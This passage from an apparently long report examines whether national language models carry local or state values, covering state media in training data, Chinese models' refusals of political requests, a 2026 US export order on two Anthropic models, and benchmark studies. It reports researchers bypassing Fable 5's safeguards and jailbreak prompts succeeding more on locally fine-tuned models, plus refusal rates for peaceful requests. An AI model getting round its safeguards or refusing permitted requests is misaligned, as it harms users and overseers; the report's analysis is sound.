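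### Text that the state wrote

A model can also pick up a government's views without its developer intending it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. They looked for documents that shared long passages with newspaper articles scripted by the government, or with articles on an official app for studying Xi Jinping's ideas. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 per cent of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24 per cent matched.

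Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. A developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of this text, because other sites repeat it. Censorship also removes text that might have balanced it. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) notes that Baidu Baike, a widely used Chinese online encyclopaedia, is heavily censored.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers continued pretraining three copies of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. They trained one on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news with similar subjects and dates, and the third on other Chinese web pages, then gave all three ordinary instruction tuning in English. They compared each copy with the original on 144 questions about China. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy gave a more pro-government answer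 than the original almost 80 per cent of the time when asked in Chinese. The other texts had a weaker effect.

The change could be large. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model and the one trained on general web pages answered yes, but the one trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

Commercial American models showed a related pattern. In a blind comparison, nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, one originally in Chinese and one in English, both presented in the same language. They judged the answer originally in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government 75 per cent of the time for questions about China, and about half the time for other questions. Other Chinese text could also lean towards the government, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of state media. The Llama experiment isolates that effect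 more directly. The evidence does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models (Fortune, 2026).

Other countries also produce such text. In a study of 37 countries, each with a language spoken mainly there, Waight and colleagues found that models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language where the press was less free. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media from 136 countries in pretraining datasets. A national model trained on a large amount of local text could therefore learn its government's views along with its people's, especially where the state controls most of the news.

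### Ordinary values

Most of this evidence concerns politics. On other values, Chinese models look much more like American ones. In the opinion comparison by Liu, Kaneko and Chu, for example, DeepSeek-R1 was no closer to Chinese respondents than GPT-5 was.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) tested Chinese models on 19 World Values Survey questions about ethics, including whether divorce, abortion and bribery can be justified, and on a questionnaire about moral concerns such as loyalty and authority. Its subtitle, "U.S. Values Persist in Chinese LLMs", summarizes the result. Questions about divorce and sexual morality are particularly useful for distinguishing Chinese from American values because Chinese respondents tend to be stricter than Americans. Questions about religion are less useful because most Chinese respondents say that religion is not important in their lives, so a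 generally secular model would match them even if it had learned nothing distinctively Chinese.

In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Segerer (2025) asked DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Gemini to rate, from 1 to 6, how much each of 40 briefly described people was like them. One description was of someone for whom getting ahead in life is important. All three models rated concern for others highly. DeepSeek gave lower ratings than the American models to descriptions of people who valued power and achievement. Segerer links this difference to collectivist culture, but a model's manner can easily look like a cultural value.

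Segerer's statistical model estimates the extra effect for DeepSeek on these descriptions as −2.08, which multiplies the odds of a higher rating by e^(−2.08), or about one-eighth, on top of DeepSeek's generally lower ratings. But the 95 per cent interval runs from −5.28 to −0.096, so the multiplier could be as small as one two-hundredth or as large as nine-tenths. DeepSeek also explained some low ratings by writing that, as an AI, it had no personal goals or ambitions. That is a view about being an AI, and is little evidence of whether DeepSeek would advise a young engineer in Shenzhen to put her career before her parents. The study included no Chinese or American respondents for comparison.

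Even the official values are not distinctive when stated in general terms. In the experiment by Xu, Xu and colleagues described earlier, Llama 3.1 agreed with options upholding the twelve "core socialist values", such as harmony and patriotism, almost as often as Qwen did. Differences appear when a question involves a particular event, leader or policy of which the state has its own account.

### The public's view and the government's interest

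A model that gives China's official answers does not necessarily represent Chinese people, who disagree with one another and sometimes with their government. The gap between the official answers and people's own views is hard to measure. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* reports that the World Values Survey lacks Chinese answers to some of the most relevant questions, including ones about security and political regimes. Where surveys do ask about politics, some people may hide their criticism.

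The experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues avoids this problem because it includes citizens who support the government and want to organise others to do the same. If the Chinese models simply favoured the government's supporters, they should help these people readily. The table shows how often the models refused, averaged over all three settings.

| Request | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
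|---|---|---|
| Help to express an opinion | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| Help to organise people | 53.7% | 65.7% |

The models refused to help a government supporter organise more often than they refused to help a critic express an opinion. On average, a request to organise raised refusals by 27 points, while opposition to the government raised them by 15. The effect of organising depended mostly on political content, since it was only 8 points for similar activities that weren't political.

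This matches what political scientists have found about censorship of Chinese social media. Censors have tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could lead to collective action, whatever the posts' politics. A state may fear any movement it does not control, even a friendly one. A refusal to help a loyal citizen arrange a peaceful rally seems unlikely to express popular Chinese values. The experiment cannot show whether regulation, company caution or training data produced the pattern.

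Having children would be a good subject for a similar test outside politics. The Chinese government used to restrict births and now encourages couples to have up to three children, but the number of births has roughly halved since 2016. The World Values Survey asks whether having children is a duty towards society. Researchers could ask Qwen and DeepSeek the same question, ask them to advise a couple who don't want children, and compare the results with the answers of younger and older Chinese respondents. If the models' answers favoured parenthood more strongly than those of either age group, official policy would be a more likely source than public opinion.

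### Limits set by American companies

Defenders of Chinese models can reply, correctly, that every developer sets limits. American companies make political choices too. Buyl and colleagues found that Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. Waight and colleagues note that xAI admitted a change had steered Grok towards a particular political topic, and that Google suspended Gemini's generation of pictures of people after complaints about historically inaccurate and sometimes offensive images. According to Fortune, Anthropic reports that Claude scored 94 per cent for political even-handedness, but the company designed the evaluation itself.

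American models in the experiment also refused requests to organise more often than requests to express an opinion. They refused 23 per cent of all requests set in China. One possible reason is that political organising can be dangerous for someone who lives there.

Chinese and American models differ in whom their limits protect. The Chinese models were strictest about China. The American models refused none of the requests set in democracies outside China, including those about American cities, so they gave no sign of shielding their own government from organised citizens.

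The law also differs. An American company can release a chatbot that criticises the president without first submitting its answers to a regulator. An executive order of July 2025 put some pressure on companies by telling federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standard of ideological neutrality, but companies can still sell other models to everyone else. In China, a company that rejects the official limits cannot lawfully offer its model to the public, so users have no domestic alternative with different politics.

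### A ChatGPT for the UAE, and Taiwan's TAIDE

An American product can also be built to follow government limits on content. Press reports have described plans for OpenAI to localise ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates in a version that would observe local limits. That version could speak Gulf Arabic well and avoid subjects the authorities consider sensitive, yet give the same advice on marriage or work as ChatGPT does elsewhere.

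Such a product would make the effect of the limits unusually easy to measure. Researchers could ask the Emirati and international versions the same questions in Arabic and English. If both used the same underlying model, any consistent differences would come from the local changes. Comparing those differences with a survey of residents would show whether the changes reflected local opinion or only official restrictions. The survey should include foreign residents, who make up most of the country's population.

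Taiwan's government has the opposite concern, that its citizens will get the mainland's official positions from models trained on Chinese text. In October 2023, Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, withdrew an experimental language model after users found that it gave its national day as 1 October, which is the mainland's, and named Xi Jinping as the country's leader. Its developers had converted training data from the simplified characters used on the mainland to the traditional ones used in Taiwan, but the converted text still reflected the mainland's point of view.

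The National Science and Technology Council had begun work on TAIDE, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, earlier that year, partly to give Taiwan a model that avoids this problem. Its developers adapted versions of Meta's Llama by training them further on text from Taiwan, including court judgments, parliamentary records and news, and later used Google's Gemma as a base. Results from Waight and colleagues suggest the concern is reasonable. When they trained Llama 2 on scripted news in simplified characters, the largest shift towards Beijing among the other languages and scripts they tested was in traditional Chinese.

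A model built on an American base may still carry such influence. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found evidence of bias from Chinese censorship in every model it tested. TAIDE's developers would therefore need to compare its answers about Taiwan with those of the original Llama or Gemma, in both scripts.

Avoiding Beijing's positions would not show that TAIDE shares the values of people in Taiwan. The World Values Survey has separate samples for Taiwan and the mainland, so researchers could test which sample TAIDE's answers on family and religion resemble more. A single national answer on Taiwan's political status would be misleading, because most people there tell pollsters they want to keep the status quo for now but disagree about whether it should eventually lead to independence, unification or neither.

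## Independence from foreign suppliers as the main aim

Taiwan's government wanted TAIDE partly to keep Beijing's positions out of the answers its citizens get. Many governments instead want a national model because a foreign company or its government could cut off their access to the company's models. In June 2026 the United States cut off access to two Anthropic models for 18 days.

### The restrictions of June 2026

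On 9 June, Anthropic released two models with the same parameters but different safeguards. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strict safeguards, and gave a small group of partners Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for defending computer systems. On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

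The directive applied inside the United States because American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as a "deemed export". Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

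The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replies in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the same vulnerabilities could be found by weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that no American order can withdraw. *Who controls access to AI?* (2026), a column in the South Korean newspaper The Dong-Ilbo, says the directive warned about organisations linked to China, but Anthropic says the directive gave no details of the concern.

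Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave approval on 26 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

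The product users got back was slightly different. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller system that screens requests, to block the Amazon technique. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. A dispute between an American company and its government had therefore changed what the model would do for users everywhere.

OpenAI restricted its release in response to a request rather than an order. On 26 June the company launched its GPT-5.6 models as a preview for selected partners. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* reported that all the partners were based in the United States, although their staff abroad could also use the models. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says that the preview was limited to around 20 partners and that the government approved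 each customer. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. It planned a general release within weeks and objected to making such a process the long-term default.

### Which governments cited the shutdown

The European Commission made the most explicit use of the shutdown. On 13 June its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that the shutdown underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, according to EFE's *Bruselas*. A day later the Commission added that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). The EU's cybersecurity agency had lost access, and the EU had to negotiate with the White House to get it back, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

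The Commission had presented its package of laws on technological sovereignty at the start of the month, before the shutdown. EFE says the package is intended to reduce dependence on American and Chinese firms by supporting European cloud companies and guaranteeing chip supplies. On that description, it deals with the infrastructure for running models, not the values in their answers.

Britain's government responded more cautiously. In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether dependence on American companies had made the country vulnerable. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, for the government, did not answer directly but said that Britain should develop technologies "that no one else can do without" (Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*). In South Korea, the vice-minister in charge of the national contest said in August that major countries were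 starting to treat AI models as strategic security assets (Seoul Shinmun). He gave this as a reason for a new support system but did not name the American order.

Many of the loudest reactions came from people outside government. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists the French politicians Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella and the Dutch politician Geert Wilders among those who called for AI sovereignty. In India, Pratyush Kumar, chief executive of Sarvam AI, which sells an alternative to foreign models, called the ban "a good instigation" for more people to recognise the need for sovereignty (The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026)).

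### Four goals that do not require local values

Gordon (2026) points out in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* that governments' aims for sovereign AI vary by region. He names personal data as the main concern in Europe, local industry in the Middle East and much of Asia, and being cut off in smaller economies. The Dong-A Ilbo's columnist adds bargaining power as another aim. A country could achieve all of these aims with a model that answers every question about family, religion or politics as an American model does.

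The simplest kind of independence is continued access to a model, which does not require changing any of its answers. A government that downloads an open-weight American model and runs it on its own computers can keep using it whatever the US government orders. A domestic model offers the same protection, but neither would have replaced what users lost in June, because the order covered only two models, both among the most capable in the world. The best model left in South Korea's contest, for example, is still well behind the world leader. A fallback of that quality would be more useful if an order covered a company's whole range, and it may be enough for routine work. Pak-Sun Ting, whose company Votee AI makes a Cantonese model, told Gordon that governments do not need the most powerful models and that his cost around $250,000 to train.

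Control of data depends on where a model runs and who can inspect the requests. The Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, warned in January 2026 that American authorities can demand data that Microsoft and Amazon store in Britain, because American law binds both companies. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the safeguards. A hospital that ran an unmodified copy of Llama on its own machines would avoid both problems but still get Llama's advice.

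A domestic industry needs customers, and most customers pay for help with work. An assistant that prepares tax returns in Korean can earn money for a Korean company regardless of its views on social questions such as divorce. South Korea's scoring rules reflect this by giving points for economic benefit but not for agreement with public opinion.

Bargaining power may not require a language model. The Dong-A Ilbo cites the Netherlands, which has a say in negotiations on chip exports because a Dutch company, ASML, is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines. Few national models are so hard to replace. South Korea's memory chips, which AI processors need, probably give it more influence in Washington than any of its language models. A national model can still help a little, since a country with a usable alternative can more easily refuse bad terms.

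The search for secure supplies can work against local values. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, responded to the shutdown by urging Indian organisations to adopt smaller open-source models from India and China. The American government cannot switch off a downloaded Chinese model, but some Chinese models give the Chinese government's account of Taiwan or Tibet. In September 2026 Humain, a Saudi company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, introduced an Arabic model built by the Chinese company MiniMax. This makes Humain less dependent on American developers but does not by itself make the model's opinions more Saudi.

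### Local values without a national model

A country can also get different values from a model without owning it. Users can name their country in a prompt, which often changes the answer, as the experiments with Gemma 2 and DeepSeek-R1 showed. A foreign company can adjust its own product, as OpenAI reportedly planned to do for the United Arab Emirates. A government could require suppliers with public contracts to test their models against a national survey and publish the results.

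The weakness of this approach is that the supplier can drop a local setting or replace the underlying model with one that responds differently to the same instructions. A ministry that had started adjusting Fable 5's answers on the day of its release would have lost access three days later and had to recheck its work in July. A country that holds the parameters can keep a version it likes for as long as it has computers to run it. Secure supply protects any local values a model already has, but does not create them.

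Jensen Huang makes a larger claim, telling governments that sovereign AI "codifies your culture". He presents the model as something like a national encyclopaedia, which a country should not leave foreigners to write. His company, Nvidia, has a strong interest in this argument, because a ministry that writes better prompts for a foreign assistant buys almost no chips, whereas a project like Japan's Noetra needs tens of thousands. A purely practical case for AI might lead several countries to share one model, but Nvidia has many more customers if every culture needs its own.

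He has an interest in making this claim, but Swallow's results in Japan support part of it. Sarvam-M's lean towards American opinion counts against it. Whether a model codifies a culture depends mainly on the text and examples it learns from, and a government can improve those without buying more processors.

### Layers of dependence

A national model can depend on foreign suppliers in some respects but not others. For each of five layers, the table shows what control a foreign supplier keeps and how that control is likely to affect the model's values.

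| Layer | What a foreign supplier or government can still do | Likely effect on values |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Refuse to sell more | None directly |
| Cloud computing | End the service or hand over data | None directly |
| Base weights (the pretrained parameters) | Withhold later versions or change their licence, but not delete copies | Large, since the adapted model starts from them |
| Instruction data | Block access to the model that writes examples, but not recall existing ones | Large, since examples teach the model how to answer |
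| Evaluation | Change or withdraw a model that acts as judge | Indirect, through the versions that developers choose to keep |

The layers with the greatest supply risk are therefore mostly not the ones that shape the opinions a model expresses. A foreign government can easily restrict chips and cloud services, but these don't shape a model's answers about marriage or religion. Base weights and instruction data can, but an export order poses little risk to a developer who has already downloaded them. A policy that concentrates on chips and data centres, as the EU's package appears to, could so make Europe much more independent without changing the opinions its models express.

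A company that trains a model from scratch on rented American processors still depends on foreign suppliers, because it needs the next shipment of processors to train its next model. Vembu made this point about India, where he noted that access to the processors is restricted.

### Ukraine: a Google base with Ukrainian data and tests

Ukraine's national model is based on Google's Gemma. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, announced the plan in late 2025 (UNN's *Ukrainian LLM to enter beta testing in spring 2026*). He said public money had to go to defence during the war, so Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, was paying for the model and would then transfer it to the state. He described Google as a strategic partner.

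The distinctively Ukrainian parts are the data and the tests. The team was collecting terabytes of material from state bodies, media and universities because text from the internet was not good enough. It also planned to build a better tokeniser for Ukrainian and its own benchmarks. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Beta testing of national LLM planned for spring 2026*, independent experts would check technical quality, ethics, safety, knowledge of the language and "understanding of the national context". Citizens would choose the model's name by voting in Diia, the government's app.

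Of the layers in the table, Ukraine depends on Google for the base weights but has planned to control evaluation itself. That is a sensible division for a country at war, since Google cannot recall a copy of Gemma that Ukraine already holds. The test of national context could also address a problem like Taiwan's. Gemma was probably trained on far more Russian text than Ukrainian, and some of that text presents Moscow's account of Crimea or the invasion. Removing such positions would make the model really differ from its base, but only on a narrow set of topics. It would show little about whether the model's answers on religion or family are closer to Ukrainians' than Gemma's are, and none of the tests Fedorov listed compares the model's answers with a survey.

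### Latam-GPT: a regional model on Meta's Llama

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence coordinates Latam-GPT, built with help from institutions in several Latin American countries. The first version, released in February 2026, adapts Meta's Llama 3.1 with text from the region and was trained on Amazon's cloud. The base model, cloud and chips were all American. The local contribution is the text, some of it from libraries, universities and public bodies whose material is hard to find on the web. The center plans to move later training to a supercomputer at a university in northern Chile, which would end its reliance on Amazon but not on foreign chipmakers.

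The project's claim is mainly about knowledge, and training can certainly give a model more knowledge of Chilean or Peruvian history than Llama has. A claim about Latin American values would be harder even to define, because Uruguay is among the most secular countries in the Americas, while religion is very important to most Guatemalans. Latinobarómetro, a long-running opinion survey, uses similar questions in most Latin American countries. Researchers could put these questions to Llama 3.1 and Latam-GPT and compare both models' answers with those from each country. No published study appears to have done this.

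### SEA-LION: one name and four kinds of base

Singapore's SEA-LION shows how loosely a regional identity can be attached to a particular set of parameters. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops it for the languages of Southeast Asia. Its main text models have had these starting points:

| Version | Starting point | Origin of the base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2023) | Random parameters | None |
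| 2 (2024) | Llama 3 | Meta, United States |
| 3 (2024) | Gemma 2, with another version on Llama 3.1 | Google and Meta, United States |
| 4 (2025) | Gemma 3, with another version on Qwen3 | Google, United States, and Alibaba, China |

AI Singapore went from training from scratch to adapting foreign models, the opposite of what South Korea requires. It probably did so because, as in Japan, adding local knowledge to a strong foreign base cost less. Changing bases also protects supply, because a developer that has adapted both American and Chinese models can continue with one if the other becomes unavailable.

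Other developers inherit these choices. Sahabat-AI, an Indonesian national model that the telecommunications company Indosat helps to build, used SEA-LION models as the base for its first versions. Those SEA-LION models were Singaporean adaptations of American models.

### What changing the base does to regional character

Each time AI Singapore changes SEA-LION's base model, it discards the old parameters but keeps the regional text, the training methods and the tests. If SEA-LION has a lasting Southeast Asian character, it must come from these, and AI Singapore has to train it into each new base.

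A simple calculation can separate the effect of the new base from that of the regional training. Let S be the similarity between a model's answers and the opinions of a population, and let G be the gain from regional training, which is the adapted model's S minus its base's S. Then

S(new version) − S(old version) = [S(new base) − S(old base)] + [G(new) − G(old)]

Suppose the old base scored 0.60 and the version adapted from it 0.66, while the new base scores 0.68 and its adapted version 0.70. The regional model has improved by 0.04, and its developer might well announce that it now represents the region better. But the credit for the improvement belongs to the foreign developer, whose new base scores 0.08 higher than the old one, while the gain from regional training fell from 0.06 to 0.02.

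Published comparisons do not yet include these numbers for values. AI Singapore's test suite, SEA-HELM, can compare SEA-LION versions with their base models, but it mainly covers language skills, instructions, safety and some cultural knowledge. The part closest to values is a set of questions about situations in Filipino daily life, which Filipinos helped write. Qatar's Fanar scored slightly higher on a test of Arab culture after it changed base models, but the new model was also much larger, which could explain the rise.

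Yu and colleagues came closer to a proper experiment with AfriqueLLM, because they adapted three bases to the same African languages, but they did not measure opinions. Researchers could run a similar experiment with the fourth generation of SEA-LION. They could put World Values Survey questions to the Gemma and Qwen versions and to the two models they came from, and compare the answers with those of Indonesians, Thais and Filipinos separately. If regional training gives a model a character of its own, the two SEA-LION models' answers should be more alike than those of their bases, and closer to the answers of people in the region. If each model's answers still resemble those of its base, Southeast Asians would be getting American or Chinese opinions depending on which base AI Singapore had chosen.

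## What the cases share and where they differ

The table lists one well-documented model from each case, and two from the Gulf.

| Model | Starting point | Main source of instruction data | Who defined the values | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M (India) | Mistral Small, France | English requests, about a third translated, with machine-written answers | Company staff, through prompts to foreign models | Opinions, knowledge, etiquette | Closer to American than Indian opinion; below Mistral's assistant on etiquette |
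| Qwen3 Swallow 8B (Japan) | Qwen3, China | The project's own tuning | No explicit definition | Everyday moral judgements | Well above Qwen3 on Japanese scenarios |
| Jais 2 (UAE) | Random parameters | Arabic material, translations and machine-written examples | Developers' rules, plus an unnamed outside model | Knowledge of Arab culture | Ahead on Islam and regional dishes, weak on religious food rules |
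| Fanar-27B (Qatar) | Gemma 3, US | Translated and machine-written examples | Developers, partly from users' complaints | Arabic language and knowledge | Slightly ahead of its base |
| K-EXAONE (South Korea) | Random parameters | LG's own tasks, some made from state data | LG, through its grading criteria | Safety; imitation of survey respondents | Top of LG's own safety test; slightly closer to the survey than Gemini 3.5 Flash |
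| Apertus (Switzerland) | Random parameters | A filtered collection of 4.2 million examples | University researchers' charter, applied by Qwen | Knowledge of Switzerland | Small version good for its size, large version behind rivals |
| N-ATLaS (Nigeria) | Llama 3, US | Machine-translated public datasets and local news | No explicit definition | Language tasks | Ahead of Llama 3 in three Nigerian languages |
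| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | The company's own base model | Mostly unpublished | The state's rules, applied by the company | Refusals, opinions | Often refuses questions on Chinese politics; no closer to Chinese opinion than GPT-5 |

Foreign models wrote, translated or judged training examples for at least four of the eight models, including Apertus, which is not built on a foreign base model. No developer in the table is known to have derived its model's values from a survey of the public. The Swiss team surveyed residents about its charter, but only after writing it.

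The tests differ too much to rank these models against one another. But several studies have given models from different countries the same questions, which makes those models easier to compare.

### The same six exams for ten models

Chae and colleagues tested ten models on exams in six languages, running each exam five times with different random seeds. Each exam had between 100 and 227 multiple-choice questions, mostly on the country's society, history, geography, language and popular culture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first four models are large, and the other six have 8 billion parameters or fewer.

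| Model | English (US) | French | Chinese | Korean | Thai | Norwegian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (US) | 100.0 | 98.1 | 81.7 | 87.6 | 72.7 | 95.1 |
| Mistral-123B (France) | 99.0 | 95.2 | 67.9 | 57.2 | 56.4 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2-72B (China) | 99.0 | 90.5 | 85.3 | 55.9 | 63.9 | 74.3 |
| HyperCLOVA X (Korea) | 85.0 | 90.5 | 54.1 | 71.7 | 46.7 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3 8B (US) | 97.0 | 81.9 | 45.9 | 37.9 | 47.1 | 62.4 |
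| Ministral-8B (France) | 92.0 | 86.7 | 55.1 | 33.8 | 35.2 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2-7B (China) | 95.0 | 89.5 | 85.3 | 42.8 | 47.6 | 57.4 |
| EXAONE 3 7.8B (Korea) | 91.0 | 69.5 | 53.2 | 44.8 | 38.8 | 45.5 |
| Typhoon-Llama3 8B (Thailand) | 93.0 | 85.7 | 46.8 | 35.9 | 45.8 | 61.4 |
| Nordic-Llama3 8B (Sweden) | 83.0 | 73.3 | 30.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 61.4 |

GPT-4o came first in every language except Chinese. It beat HyperCLOVA X by 16 points in Korean and Typhoon by 27 in Thai. Qwen2-72B led in Chinese, but the spacing of the scores suggests it answered only about four more of the 109 questions correctly than GPT-4o. Qwen2-7B matched Qwen2-72B exactly in Chinese but did worse than it in the other five languages. One possible reason is that the Chinese questions came from C-Eval, a public benchmark Alibaba uses to promote its models, so both versions may have seen similar questions in training.

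Chae and colleagues also had 15 native speakers rate longer responses from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote them. In one task, the models answered questions about customs, such as which kinds of physical contact a business traveller should avoid in Thailand. In the other, they continued a passage from a well-known novel, such as Mo Yan's *Red Sorghum*. One rating measured how well the text suited the society's norms.

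| Language | Local or regional model | Its advice | GPT-4o's advice | Its story | GPT-4o's story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Mistral-123B | 4.8 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Korean | HyperCLOVA X | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Only HyperCLOVA X beat GPT-4o, and only on stories. The study had 15 raters for six languages, an average of two or three per language. The Korean story ratings move in steps of a third of a point, so HyperCLOVA X's lead could come from a single rater giving it one extra point. Nordic-Llama3's low ratings may reflect poor writing more than culture, since its advice scored only 1.3 for fluency. Also, its developer is Swedish, and the study had no Swedish exam.

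### Small models compared with their bases and rivals

GPT-4o is probably much larger than most of these models, so comparing the small ones with each other shows more about the effect of local training. Neither Typhoon nor Nordic-Llama3 beat its base, Llama 3 8B, in the language its developer had adapted it for. Typhoon got about three fewer of the 227 Thai questions right than Llama 3 did, and Nordic-Llama3 got one fewer of the 101 Norwegian questions right. Nordic-Llama3 also lost much of Llama 3's ability in Chinese, Korean and Thai.

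Both adapted models were also less safe than Llama 3. Chae and colleagues combined ten harmful requests with 75 prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The attacks worked on Llama 3 in 15.6 per cent of cases, and two to three times as often on the adapted models. Local fine-tuning can therefore weaken the safeguards a foreign developer built into a model without adding measurable local knowledge.

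EXAONE, which LG trained from scratch, did better in Korean than every foreign model of its size. But its lead over Qwen2-7B was only about three questions out of 145. The standard error of a difference between two scores p₁ and p₂ on a test of n questions is roughly

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

For EXAONE and Qwen2-7B, the formula gives a standard error of 5.8 percentage points, almost three times the gap between them. The formula overstates the error somewhat, because all the models answered the same questions. EXAONE leads Llama 3 by a little more than one standard error and Ministral by about two. GPT-4o leads HyperCLOVA X by more than three standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

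A model's local knowledge probably depends more on the amount and quality of local text than on whether it was trained from scratch or adapted from a foreign model. These results might suggest an advantage for training from scratch, but Japan's Swallow gained a great deal of local knowledge from continued pretraining. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the exams tested knowledge rather than values. HyperCLOVA X's results on KorNAT showed that local knowledge does not guarantee agreement with a country's people.

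### Whether origin shows in a model's values

Researchers disagree about whether a model's values reflect those of the country that produced it. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) concludes that they do. The researchers tested two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) on 281 statements from the debating website Kialo. The same four models first labelled each statement with one of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions and rated what agreement would imply on a scale from −2 to +2. The researchers then asked each model whether it agreed with each statement. The main comparison used English for the American models and Chinese for the Chinese ones.

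The American models generally agreed that "unpaid internships should be banned". The Chinese models generally disagreed, and disagreeing counts as accepting unequal power. The American models also supported a shorter working year in developed countries, while the Chinese models opposed it. The researchers report that the differences between the two groups of models followed those between Americans and Chinese people in Hofstede's data on all six dimensions.

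But this comparison left out every statement on which the two groups gave the same answer. The researchers also stretched the remaining scores to fit Hofstede's scale from 0 to 100. Both steps can make the groups look further apart than they are. They would not by themselves produce differences in the right direction on every dimension, so there may be a small real effect.

The averages for all the relevant statements suggest that the difference between American and Chinese models is small. Across the six dimensions, an American and a Chinese model differ by 0.31 points on average when each uses its home language, while two models from the same country differ by 0.44. DeepSeek's answers showed as little acceptance of unequal power as the American models' did, and Qwen accounts for most of the apparently Chinese pattern.

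The labels are another weakness. Four people, whom the researchers describe as coming from the United States and Europe, checked a sample and confirmed about 95 per cent of the decisions about which dimension a statement concerned. They agreed less on what a statement implied, differing by up to 1.2 points on average. Some statements, such as one on abolishing the Electoral College, concern American institutions, and a Chinese model's answers to them are weak evidence of its attitude to hierarchy.

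Other studies found little sign of a national character. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* had five American and five Chinese models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as an average person from each of 20 countries. It measured the fit with

ratio = (country's distance from the world average) / (models' distance from the country)

A model that gave the world average for every country would score 1 each time. The ten models together scored 1.99 for the United States but only 0.87 for China, so their answers fitted China less well than the world average would have. The Chinese models fitted American culture even better than the American models did, whether the prompts were in English or Chinese. But the researchers told the models which country to represent, so this tests how well they can be steered.

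In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) put 63 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey to ten models in 11 languages. The answers were remarkably similar wherever the models came from. They were neutral on most topics and progressive on some, such as social tolerance. They were also biased towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

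*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) tests three small models on a single question, how important God is in one's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. The models are Google's Gemma 3, the Polish model Bielik and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Each model answered as 63 kinds of people, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. The table gives the average distance between the models' answers and those of real people, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

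| Model | Chinese people | Slovaks | Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma 3 (US) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3-4B (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

Slovaks stand in for Poles, who were not in this wave of the survey. No model was closest to its own country's people, and Qwen was furthest from the Chinese. More than half of Chinese respondents chose 1, the lowest importance, but Qwen mostly answered 7 or 8 for them. Bielik gave low answers for Chinese people, so it had evidently learned that most of them are secular.

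### Why the studies disagree

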